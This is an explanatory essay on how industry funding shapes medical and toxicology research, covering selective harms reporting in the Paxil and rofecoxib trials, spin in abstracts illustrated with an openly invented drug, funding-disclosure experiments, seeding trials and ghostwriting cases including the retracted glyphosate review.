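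In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal that published Study 329 attached its first warning to the article in 2025, after 24 years.

### Deaths in the rofecoxib dementia trials

Deaths are harder to relabel than mood changes, but a company can still choose which deaths to count. Merck ran two trials to test whether its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Protocol 091 followed 692 patients with the disease for a year, and protocol 078 followed 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment for up to four years. The drug did not help in either trial.

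An intention-to-treat analysis counts every death in the patient's assigned group, including deaths after the patient stopped the drug. An on-treatment analysis stops counting soon after the last dose. It can be more sensitive if a drug is dangerous only while people take it. But if the damage lasts or the drug makes people ill enough to quit, an on-treatment analysis misses deaths that the drug caused.

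Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from lawsuits to compare Merck's counts of deaths. Each ratio below is one death rate divided by another.

| Deaths in the two trials combined | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal intention-to-treat analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 2.9 |
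| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | 1.7 |
| On-treatment deaths in the journal articles, 2004 and 2005 | 33 of 1,071 | 17 of 1,078 | 2.0 |
| Independent intention-to-treat analysis of the full data | 57 of 1,069 | 29 of 1,074 | 2.0 |

The internal analysis, adjusted for age and sex, found that rofecoxib tripled the risk of death (interval 1.55 to 5.77). Three months later, Merck reported to the FDA that its review of the deaths identified no specific increased risk. For that report, Merck counted deaths over a different period in each trial, and both choices made the gap between rofecoxib and placebo smaller than in the internal analysis. For protocol 078, it stopped counting 14 days after treatment ended, which lowered the rofecoxib deaths from 21 to 15 and left the placebo deaths at 9. For protocol 091, it kept counting for three months after the trial,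 which raised the rofecoxib deaths from 13 to 14 and the placebo deaths from 3 to 8. The gap in the report fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07).

In December 2001 the FDA asked whether the trial's safety board and ethics committees knew about the excess deaths. Merck replied that the differences were small and most consistent with chance. It had not told the ethics committees, and protocol 078 had no safety board, the independent group that can see results during a trial and recommend stopping it. The trial went on for about two more years, and in that time another 20 patients on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died. The FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003. In the full data, 21 patients on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo died of heart disease, while cancer deaths were about equal.

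The journal articles did report how many patients died. The article on protocol 078 reported 24 deaths on rofecoxib and 15 on placebo during treatment or shortly after. It listed later deaths separately, with 17 on rofecoxib and 5 on placebo. The totals were 41 and 20, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. But the article included no statistical test of the deaths and described the drug as "generally well tolerated". The article on protocol 091 labeled all 11 deaths it reported "non-drug related".

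Merck responded in 2008 that it had given the FDA complete mortality data, and that the criticism came from consultants to lawyers suing it. Kronmal had been a paid expert for the plaintiffs, but Psaty took no part in the litigation. Merck's first point is consistent with the documents if "complete" includes the data sent in 2003. The dispute is about what the agency and the patients could have known in 2001, and the most damaging evidence on that is an analysis by Merck's own statistician.

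### Why the pooled evidence doesn't settle the matter

The Cochrane review found no significant difference in harms results by funding, but this estimate comes from only four papers, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality. The risk ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so company-funded studies might report favorable harms results anywhere from about a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often. The efficacy estimate was more precise, with 25 papers and an interval from 1.17 to 1.37.

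This is compatible with what happened in Study 329 and the rofecoxib trials, because a comparison of published results can't detect harms that the articles left out or renamed. None of the three articles reported a statistically significant excess of suicidal behavior or deaths, so a reviewer who relied on significance would code all of them as favorable. The reviewer would also code as favorable many small independent trials that reported every event but had too few patients to show a difference. The ratio could therefore be close to 1 even if sponsors hid harms fairly often.

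Like the antidepressant and gabapentin cases, these two don't show how common the problem is. An equally thorough check might find just as many harms missing from reports of independent trials. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients' original records with the published articles for a sample of both kinds of trial. This would be slow, since reading a third of the forms for Study 329 alone took about a thousand hours.

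## Conclusions more favorable than the data, and their effect on readers

The article on Merck's larger dementia trial listed the deaths on rofecoxib but described the drug as well tolerated, a more favorable conclusion than the data supported. Authors can overstate benefits in the same way, and many doctors read only the abstract.

A company's drug may also be praised more because it did better. Researchers therefore test whether funding affects interpretation by comparing conclusions while holding the results as constant as they can.

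### Similar results, different conclusions

*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) examined 370 trials from 25 Cochrane meta-analyses and recorded whether the trial authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice. They did in 51% of trials with only for-profit funding, 35% with mixed funding, 30% with no reported funding source and 16% with only nonprofit funding.

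The first and last of these shares give an odds ratio of about 5.5. After adjustment for the treatment's effect, adverse events and features such as trial quality and sample size, the ratio was 5.3 (confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4). Differences in measured benefits and harms therefore seem to explain little of the gap. But the adjustment used the outcome each Cochrane meta-analysis chose, which was not always the one the trial's authors cared about most. Some authors may have based their recommendation on a real benefit that the adjustment missed.

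A second method is to code results and conclusions separately. *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) did this for 124 meta-analyses of blood pressure drugs, and counted a result as favorable if it favored the drug by a statistically significant margin. Of the 49 meta-analyses with ties to a single drug company, 27 (55%) had favorable results but 45 (92%) had favorable conclusions. At least 18 therefore had favorable conclusions without favorable results.

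Company ties predicted favorable conclusions but not favorable results. The odds ratio for favorable conclusions was 5.11 (1.54 to 16.92) after adjustment for quality. The unadjusted ratio of 4.09 implies that 55 of the other 75 meta-analyses (73%) had favorable conclusions, compared with 92% of those with company ties.

A favorable conclusion can be fair without a significant result, for example when a new drug works as well as an older one and has fewer side effects. But authors with nonprofit ties could have reasoned the same way, and their conclusions closely matched their results.

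Yank did most of the coding alone and knew about the ties. A reader's letter to the BMJ, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), objected that this could have biased the judgments. Bero recoded 24 of the meta-analyses without knowing about the ties. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the two coders' agreement was 0.74 for results but only 0.60 for conclusions. A BMJ editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, considered the main findings likely to be robust anyway. The team had also predicted a link between the ties and the results but did not find one, which is some evidence that their expectations did not drive the coding. This evidence is limited, because expectations have less room to affect the coding of results than of conclusions.

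*Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses* (Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche, 2006) paired 24 journal reviews with Cochrane reviews of the same two drugs for the same disease, published within two years of each other. Eight of the journal reviews had industry support, and seven of those drew a conclusion. All seven recommended the new drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did, although the estimated effects of the drugs were similar on average in the two groups of reviews.

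Two of the pairs covered exactly the same trials:

- **Enoxaparin for acute heart disease.** Both teams pooled the same two trials, with 7,081 patients. The Cochrane authors noted that the older drug was cheaper and asked for longer trials. The industry-supported authors cited an economic study in which enoxaparin lowered the total cost of care.
- **Amisulpride for schizophrenia.** Both teams pooled the same 14 trials and saw signs that unfavorable trials were missing. The Cochrane authors urged caution. The industry-supported authors dismissed the problem because the manufacturer said there were no other trials. (Theirs was the review without a conclusion.)

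In other pairs of reviews, the evidence differed too. The two reviews of the antidepressant paroxetine shared only 15 trials. The industry-supported review included another 24, of which 20 came from unpublished data on file.

Caution was not peculiar to Cochrane, although Jørgensen and Gøtzsche worked at a Cochrane center and Cochrane authors may write more cautiously than others. Of the 16 journal reviews with undeclared, nonprofit or no support, only three recommended the new drug without reservations.

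A later comparison, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, found a smaller gap. Authors recommended the new drug without reservations in 4 of 10 industry-supported meta-analyses and 4 of 18 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sponsor sold the new drug but not the drug it was compared with in all four of the industry-supported meta-analyses that recommended it without reservations, and in only three of the six that did not. These numbers are very small, but they fit the statin trials, where the sponsor's particular product mattered more than industry funding in general.

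An author's conflicts of interest can matter even when no company pays for the work. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and found five that reached favorable conclusions despite unfavorable results. All five had authors with conflicts of interest, and none had industry sponsorship. The Cochrane review of drug and device studies found that results and conclusions agreed less often when industry paid for the study.

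### One trial, two abstracts

Spin is wording that makes results look better than they are. The usual definition, from Boutron, Dutton, Ravaud and Altman (2010), covers ways of reporting a trial that emphasize a treatment's benefit although the primary outcome showed no significant difference, or that distract readers from that outcome. It applies "whatever their motive" (quoted in Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*), so an author can produce spin without meaning to deceive.

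Here is a fair abstract for an invented trial of an invented drug, velorin:

> **Velorin for the prevention of migraine: a randomized trial.** We randomly assigned 240 adults with frequent migraine to velorin or placebo for 12 weeks. Migraine days per month, the primary outcome, fell by 3.1 with velorin and 2.6 with placebo. The difference of 0.5 days was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 1.4). Of six secondary outcomes, only painkiller use favored velorin. Dizziness affected 15% of patients on velorin and 5% on placebo. The trial did not show that velorin prevents migraine better than placebo.

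And here is the same trial with spin:

> **Velorin reduces the burden of migraine.** We randomly assigned 240 adults with frequent migraine to velorin or placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on velorin had 3.1 fewer migraine days per month than before treatment (P < 0.001), with a trend toward greater improvement than on placebo. Velorin also significantly reduced painkiller use (P = 0.04). Patients tolerated it well. Velorin is an effective new option, and doctors should consider it early in treatment.

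Every number in the second version is accurate. The misleading impression comes from the choice of facts and the wording around them.

| Wording with spin | Why it misleads |
|---|---|
| "Reduces the burden of migraine" | The title asserts a benefit that the trial did not establish. |
| "3.1 fewer migraine days per month than before treatment" | Patients on placebo improved by 2.6 days, so most of the change was probably not due to the drug. |
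| "A trend toward greater improvement" | The difference was small enough to be due to chance. |
| "Significantly reduced painkiller use" | This was the only success among six secondary outcomes. If they were independent, a useless drug would have at least one such success about 14% of the time. |
| "Patients tolerated it well" | Dizziness was three times as common as on placebo. |
| "An effective new option" | The primary outcome, which the abstract never identifies, gave no clear evidence that the drug works. |

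Spin differs from the selective reporting in the antidepressant and gabapentin papers because an article with spin usually includes the disappointing result somewhere. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because a doctor who reads only the abstract misses the result either way.

The form of spin varies with the kind of study. When a trial compares two active treatments and finds no significant difference, authors often conclude that the treatments work equally well, but a trial designed to show superiority can't establish that. In observational studies, authors often write that one thing increases another when they have shown only that the two occur together.

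### How common spin is, and whether funding predicts it

Boutron's team examined 72 trials published in December 2006 with nonsignificant primary outcomes. More than half had misleading conclusions, according to *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, a recent study of allergy trials. Chiu and colleagues reviewed 35 reports on spin, including the one by Boutron's team. In trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, the median share of abstracts with spin was about 60% (range 40% to 68%). About 30% of abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions, such as recommending the treatment or failing to acknowledge that the primary outcome was nonsignificant.

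*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covered 93 heart trials of this kind and found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts. In their results sections, 14% of the abstracts focused on significant secondary outcomes, 11% on subgroups and 9% on changes within one treatment group. A newer paper, *Three in every four systematic reviews and meta‐analyses*, found spin in 18 of 24 abstracts of reviews on knee ligament surgery.

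These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as spin. One study that Chiu and colleagues included found spin in all ten trials of implanted defibrillators, but it counted, among other things, failing to mention that benefits would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026) notes that it is not always easy to tell a balanced presentation from a misleading one.

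Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found no clear difference in spin between company-funded studies and others, with a risk ratio of 1.08 (0.87 to 1.34). Given the evidence on conclusions, one would expect more spin in company-funded studies. Bero worked on both this review and the blood pressure study, so researchers' opposing views of industry are unlikely to explain the contrast.

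*Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* also found no association between funding and overly favorable conclusions, in 92 heart trials without significant results. Authors concluded that the treatment was superior in 7 of the 37 industry-funded trials (19%) and, judging from the totals, in 3 of the 20 publicly funded ones (15%).

The findings may be compatible, because most reports on spin record only whether it is present. A hopeful phrase about a trend and a recommendation can both count as spin, so funding could make conclusions stronger without making spin more common. Many of the reports also cover only trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. If a sponsor leaves a failed trial unpublished, or its authors replace the failed outcome with a successful one, that trial is left out of the sample.

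The simplest explanation is that publicly funded researchers also want their treatments to succeed. A nonsignificant primary outcome was the only factor that several reports linked to spin. The contrast between registered reports and ordinary psychology papers also supports this explanation. Company funding seems to affect the final recommendation, particularly in reviews, more than it affects whether a trial report contains any spin.

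But some spin is deliberate. Chiu and colleagues cite a study of internal documents on gabapentin. One was a company email with the subject line "spinning Serpell", a reference to a trial's lead investigator. Its writer asked how to make a comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

### What spin does to readers

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested the effect of spin on 300 clinicians, most of whom had published or worked on trials. The team chose published abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, and rewrote them without the spin. Each clinician read one abstract, with or without spin, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

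Clinicians gave treatments an average rating of 3.6 when the abstract had spin and 2.9 when it did not, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The confidence interval for the 0.71-point difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small. Clinicians also rated the trials with spin as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1). They may have noticed missing information, such as an unnamed primary outcome, and still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

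Patients and their caregivers seem easier to sway. In Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, which used news stories about drug studies, readers of the versions with spin rated the benefit 1.7 to 2.3 points higher on average. The texts differed from those given to more expert readers, so the larger effect may reflect stronger spin as well as less expertise.

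### What disclosed funding does to readers

Journals publish funding statements partly so that readers can allow for possible bias. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether doctors do this. They sent 503 American internists abstracts about three invented drugs, and 269 responded. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* describes the design, in which each drug had nine abstracts that combined three levels of rigor with three disclosures: company funding, National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding, or no mention of funding.

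For one cholesterol drug, the high-rigor version described a 36-month, double-blind trial that compared the drug with an existing one and counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The low-rigor version described a four-month, unblinded trial that measured only cholesterol.

Rigor had the largest effect on the doctors' willingness to prescribe. The odds of a higher willingness score were nearly five times as great for high-rigor trials as for low-rigor ones, and about twice as great with NIH funding as with company funding. The doctors also had less confidence in company-funded trials and rated them as less rigorous, although the methods were the same.

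The experiment probably overstates the effect of company money alone. The company disclosure also said the lead author was a consultant to the company, so doctors may have reacted to that. NIH funding is hard to win and may have served as a mark of quality. The doctors also knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's blog. Some may have given the response they thought a careful doctor should give.

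In two other experiments, industry funding reduced readers' confidence little or not at all. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* tested 354 general practitioners using real abstracts of company-funded trials. Disclosing the funding, or both the funding and the authors' conflicts of interest, had no large effect on confidence in the conclusions. However, the experiment was designed to detect only a large difference. It also compared abstracts with and without disclosures, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing company funding with NIH funding.

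*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* tested how Dutch psychiatrists judged an abstract describing a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Disclosing industry funding did not change how credible or clinically relevant they found the trial, even though they expressed critical views of the drug industry. Psychiatrists who met with company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible, while those with more research experience found it less credible. Some readers ignore disclosure, so it can't be relied on to correct for bias.

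### Whether doctors should discount company-funded trials

Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned that the discount applied even to large, well-designed trials. They argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigor, not its funding (Darrow, 2012, *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*). Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, agreed in an editorial called "Believe the Data". He pointed out that NIH-funded researchers also have careers to advance, and said that we owe trial patients "the courtesy of believing the data".

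The reply on the journal's blog was that an abstract, or even an eight-page article, can't show every decision that affects a result. A trial can be large, randomized and blinded and still use a weak comparator or a substituted primary outcome. Standard quality checklists don't explain the funding effect, which supports this reply.

The medical ethicist Howard Brody similarly noted in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?* (2012) that finding out what is misleading in a seven-page article might mean reading 8,500 pages of data. He also considered the argument about respect for patients irrelevant to whether readers should be suspicious. Doctors can respect the data and still distrust the conclusions drawn from them. In the blood pressure meta-analyses, company ties predicted favorable conclusions but not favorable results, which is a reason to discount the conclusions first and read the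 results.

The right size for the discount is much harder to determine. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that discounting company-funded work is rational to the extent that hidden problems are more common in it, but that examples of misconduct don't show how much more common they are.

How much doctors should discount a favorable company-funded trial depends partly on how often the drugs in such trials are better than the existing treatment. Suppose that half of the drugs in trials are better, and that trials of these drugs are favorable 80% of the time whoever pays. Suppose also that trials of the other drugs are favorable 20% of the time with independent funding and 40% of the time with company funding. The chance that a drug is better is then 80% after a favorable independent trial and 67% after a favorable company-funded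 one, so some discount is justified. But if two thirds of the drugs in company-funded trials are better, instead of half, the chance after a favorable company-funded trial is also 80%, and no discount is justified.

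## Company documents on ghostwriting and control of data

A journal article names its authors and often its funder, but it seldom explains who designed the study, ran the statistics or wrote the first draft. A doctor who wants to discount a company-funded trial therefore can't tell how much of the work the company did. Researchers have looked for this information in trial protocols, which often state who will own the data and who must approve a manuscript, and in confidential surveys of authors about who did the work. Company emails and drafts can show how a particular paper was produced, but outsiders rarely see them unless someone sues.

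All of these records have weaknesses. A protocol shows what the parties planned, which may differ from what they did. Authors may not admit in a survey that someone else wrote their paper. Lawsuits, as with gabapentin, tend to expose the worst cases.

A ghost author is someone who did enough work to deserve credit but isn't named as an author. If that person drafted the text, the practice is called ghostwriting. A guest author is a named author who contributed little.

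### Rights over data and publication

The ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark gave researchers access to trial protocols that the committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) started from 274 protocols. Of those trials, 102 were published, and companies had initiated 44 of the 102. The sample includes every published company trial that these committees approved in those years, so it is much closer to ordinary practice than a set of lawsuits.

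In 2006 the same team had reported on publication rights in these 44 trials. Some protocols gave the sponsor ownership of the data or required its approval of the manuscript, and another 18 contained other constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as they accumulated, and in 16 more it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of this appeared in the published reports.

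Access to accumulating data matters because a sponsor could stop the trial as soon as the results looked good. Suppose a drug is useless and its sponsor tests the results five times at equal intervals, stopping at the first significant difference. The chance of finding one rises from 5% with a single test to about 14%. There are also good reasons to look early, such as protecting patients from a harmful drug, and statisticians can set stricter thresholds to allow for the extra looks. The protocols show that sponsors could have stopped at a convenient moment, but they don't show whether any did.

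A Danish drug industry body publicly attacked the 2006 study and then formally accused the researchers of scientific misconduct, as Gornall reported in the BMJ in 2009. But the team also found similar constraints in 44 newer protocols, from 2004, and a much larger study later found them too.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 trial protocols, of which 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company had the right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. Only 39 agreements (9%) imposed no constraints. The 86% combines two different powers, since a company that can only review a manuscript may correct an error but can't block publication.

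Of 268 published trials whose protocols described these agreements, 197 (74%) did not report them in the paper. The other 71 did, but only 52 of their descriptions matched the protocol.

Company involvement remains normal in more recent trials. In the survey of 200 industry-funded trials cited in the CONSORT guideline, funders helped design 92% of the trials, and their employees co-authored 87% of the papers. Some of this involvement may have been real collaboration, so these figures don't show how often the company had the final say.

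### Ghost authors in the Danish trials

Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) compared each of the 44 protocols with the trial's main publication. They counted someone as a ghost author if that person wrote the protocol, analyzed the data or wrote the manuscript but was not named as an author, as a member of a study group or writing committee, or in the acknowledgments. They found evidence of at least one ghost author in 33 trials (75%, confidence interval 60% to 87%). The share rose to 91% when they also counted people who were thanked in the paper but not listed as authors.

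In 31 of the trials counted in this 75%, the ghosts whom the team identified were statisticians, so the figure is not the share of papers that companies secretly wrote. *A portrait of commissioned literature*, a 2026 study, nevertheless includes it among estimates of "the ghostwritten literature". The team had little information about who drafted the papers and probably missed some writers. The team's study therefore gives strong evidence that readers did not know who analyzed the data, but much weaker evidence about who wrote the text.

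Whether a missing statistician counts as a ghost author also depends on the definition of authorship. *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* (Wager, 2007) notes that the criterion used by Gøtzsche and colleagues only loosely follows the medical editors' guidelines. Those guidelines required an author to have helped with the design, data or analysis, to have drafted or critically revised the article, and to have approved the final version. A statistician who ran the analysis but never saw the manuscript would not qualify. Gøtzsche and colleagues object that this lets a company exclude the statistician from the writing and then use that exclusion to justify giving no credit.

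Other details of the Danish trials support the view that companies controlled the analysis. None of the protocols stated that the clinical investigators would take part in analyzing the data, and 26 stated that the company would do the analysis or write the study report or manuscript. Five protocols named their own author. All five were company employees, and none appeared anywhere in the published paper. Yet every paper had clinicians among its authors.

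At least 28 of the 44 papers listed a company employee as an author, so many readers could see that the company had taken part, though not what it had done. Some employees may have been left off because they changed jobs in the roughly five years between a protocol's approval and the paper. Gøtzsche and colleagues also suspect a commercial motive for the omissions, because a paper that seems to come entirely from clinicians is better marketing.

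They also suggest that company-funded trials may recommend the new drug so often partly because writers want to please their clients. This is plausible, but the study they cite, by Als-Nielsen and colleagues, compared conclusions by who funded the trial, not by who drafted the paper. A direct test would compare the conclusions of company-drafted and independently drafted papers with similar results.

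### How Merck produced papers and trials on rofecoxib

The lawsuits over Merck's painkiller rofecoxib exposed the deaths in its dementia trials and produced a large public database of company documents. In 2008 Ross and colleagues used documents created mostly between 1996 and 2004 to reconstruct how papers on the drug were produced. Merck employees wrote up clinical trials, and an academic then often became first author. For review articles, unacknowledged writers often prepared the manuscript, and an academic then became its author.

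By the time an outside expert joins, someone has already chosen which results to emphasize and how to describe them. The expert can still demand changes, but rebuilding the argument takes more effort than editing the draft. Readers see an academic's name first and are likely to assume that the academic led the work.

An article in The Rheumatologist confirmed from the same database that some papers on rofecoxib had ghostwriters or a misleading order of authors, but it found no support for the accusation against one review with a single author. The only document containing that author's name was a grant request that cited one of the author's articles. Someone unrelated had sent it to a different company, and it had nothing to do with rofecoxib. One member of Ross's team had read all the documents and coauthors had checked a selection, which makes such mistakes harder to catch.

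Merck's files also describe a seeding trial, a study that a company designs to look like research but runs mainly for marketing. The marketing targets the doctors who enroll patients, because they may keep prescribing a new drug after using it in a trial. Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, examined a trial that compared rofecoxib with the older painkiller naproxen. Its stated purpose was to learn how well each drug worked and how well patients' stomachs and intestines tolerated it.

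According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, Merck's marketing division designed the trial and collected, analyzed and disseminated its data. The company hid the division's role and the marketing aims from patients, doctors and ethics boards. After the FDA approved rofecoxib, Merck tracked how many prescriptions the participating doctors wrote for it and for a competing drug. Hill told reporters, according to ABC7 New York, that the doctors received a kit on how to talk to other doctors about rofecoxib, and that another Merck trial was already studying its digestive safety.

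Merck replied that the trial's aims were scientific. According to the trade publication MM+M, its head of scientific affairs, Jonathan Edelman, said that Hill and colleagues had relied on a limited selection of documents and failed to distinguish the company's research department from its marketing department. The complaint about selection is reasonable, since readers can't tell from the released documents what the others contained. But a trial can have both scientific and marketing aims, and counting the investigators' prescriptions has no obvious scientific use.

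A trial conducted for marketing can still produce an accurate comparison. The more serious problems are that patients accepted the risks of an experiment without knowing its purpose, and that the people responsible for sales controlled the data.

### The glyphosate review and its retraction

The best-known recent case concerns a review, published in 2000 by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, of the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weed killer Roundup. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under expected conditions of use. No Monsanto employee was listed as an author. In the acknowledgments, they thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and named others who had given "scientific support".

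A lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer made Monsanto's internal emails public in 2017. In a 2015 email, an employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, Undark, 2025) describes other emails in which employees praised colleagues for their work on the review's manuscript, including "writing" it.

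The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the emails emerged. Kaurov and Oreskes had requested the retraction that July. Co-editor-in-chief Martin van den Berg said nobody had complained to him before, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Most of the concerns in the retraction notice were about the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unnamed co-writers. Another was that the authors relied on unpublished Monsanto studies for their conclusion about cancer when other studies existed. The extract quoted by Nestle (2025) indicates that undisclosed payment for work on the article was also a concern.

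Kaurov and Oreskes found that the review was among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate, and that the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its doubtful origins. Public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand cited it without caveats even after 2017. These citations don't measure how much the review changed decisions. The European Food Safety Authority said that ghostwriting of the review would not have altered its own assessment.

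That statement is part of the defense that Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues published in 2026 as *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. The 66 signatories want the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that the retraction notice identified no scientific error, that the European regulator found the declaration of interest clear, and that an inquiry by Williams's medical college found no support for the ghostwriting claim. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company could not have supplied them. Later reviewers, including several regulators, had access to all the data and reached similar conclusions.

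The argument about competitors' data explains why the authors did not use those studies, but a review that depends on one company's data is still incomplete. Not all the later reviews are independent of Monsanto, either. The editorial cites a 2015 review by Helmut Greim and others, including a Monsanto employee, and Greim is also one of the 66 signatories. It also cites a 2016 review with Williams as first author, which its journal corrected in 2018. That year, three of Williams's glyphosate papers received long corrections because they had not fully disclosed Monsanto's role or the authors' ties to the company. The regulators' assessments are better support, but they don't end the dispute over safety, since the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015.

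Borgert's own position on authorship is less firm than the editorial's. Borgert, a consultant who has worked for Monsanto and Bayer, said in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) that standards of authorship have changed and that company scientists would be expected to supply written summaries of their studies. But he conceded that if the outside authors had only edited and signed the paper, the Monsanto scientists probably should have been authors even by the standards of 2000. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that the acknowledgments described Monsanto's role appropriately.

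An acknowledgment of "scientific support" can satisfy a regulator who knows how such reviews are written and still mislead other readers, because the phrase could mean answering a few questions or drafting whole sections. The email is strong evidence that Monsanto did extensive drafting, because an employee wrote it privately and had no reason to exaggerate the company's role. But it is a brief recollection written 15 years later, and it doesn't show how much of the draft the three authors changed.

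The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating the 2015 review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). The evidence against these papers seems weaker. The 2015 email mentions Greim, Kier and Kirkland only as possible names for a planned publication, which is little evidence of who wrote their existing ones. Kirkland denies that the 2013 paper had a ghostwriter, and Bayer points out that the 2015 review listed its Monsanto author.

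### How common ghostwriting is

Cases from lawsuits can't show how common ghostwriting is. Suppose companies ghostwrote 100 of 1,000 papers, and lawyers obtained the files on 30 and publicized the ten most damaging. All ten public cases might involve ghostwriting even though the true rate was 10%. Other cases can stay hidden because most products never lead to a major lawsuit, and some companies or writing agencies have erased the editing history of documents before submitting them to journals.

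Experts therefore have to guess how common these practices are. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty told ABC7 New York that seeding trials are probably "standard practice" at some level but come to light only through litigation. John Ioannidis of Stanford University told AFP much the same about ghostwritten papers after the glyphosate retraction. Both may be right, but a hidden practice would look rare from outside whether or not it was common.

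Surveys give lower figures for ghost authorship than the Danish protocols. A confidential survey of authors in six medical journals had a 69% response rate. Of 809 articles, 11% had ghost authors according to *A portrait of commissioned literature*, and 13% according to Gøtzsche and colleagues. Some authors probably concealed ghosts. But the survey also included editorials and opinion pieces and was not limited to company-initiated work, so its figure would probably be lower even if everyone had answered honestly.

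Companies can also control much more than the writing. *Ghost Management* (2007) uses its title phrase for companies' behind-the-scenes control of research and publication, which may not involve ghostwriting. Some authors may not know about this control, because they see only their own part of the work. An internal list of publications that emerged from a lawsuit involving Pfizer led to an estimate that communication companies hired by Pfizer had managed 18% to 40% of the articles on its antidepressant Zoloft. This estimate is more useful than a collection of scandals because it covers the whole literature on one drug, but Zoloft may not be typical.

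Even the Monsanto emails contain less outright ghostwriting than the headlines suggest. *The "Monsanto papers" and the nature of ghostwriting and related practices* (2023) examined three review articles and a journal supplement of five more. It found only two cases with clear evidence that unnamed people had drafted the manuscript, and no evidence that any of the outside authors had contributed too little to deserve authorship. More often, Monsanto controlled the content in subtler ways, and the author lists understated its role. Apart from the supplement, the articles complied with their journals' disclosure rules.

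### The defense of company involvement

Companies have good reasons to take part in research on their products. They often know a drug or chemical better than anyone else and may hold data that no university has. Large trials in many countries need experienced statisticians. Companies must also report trial results to regulators, so their staff will analyze the data whether or not an academic does. Professional writers can help busy clinicians publish results that might otherwise never appear, and guidelines from editors and the industry permit this if the paper acknowledges the writer.

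Practice in the Danish trials fell well short of those guidelines, with medical writers acknowledged in only four of the 44 papers. The defense is also much stronger for some kinds of involvement than for others:

| What the company does | How far the defense applies |
|---|---|
| Its statisticians analyze the trial | Well, if the paper names them and outsiders can check the data |
| It pays a professional writer | Well, if the paper names the writer and the payer, and the authors decide what it concludes |
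| It checks a manuscript before publication | Well for correcting errors, but not for blocking an unwelcome result |
| It can stop a trial early | Well for safety or under rules set in advance, but not at will |
| Its staff draft a review that outside experts sign | Poorly, because expertise is a reason to name the staff as authors |
| Its marketing staff run a trial and hide the purpose | Not at all, because patients can't give informed consent |

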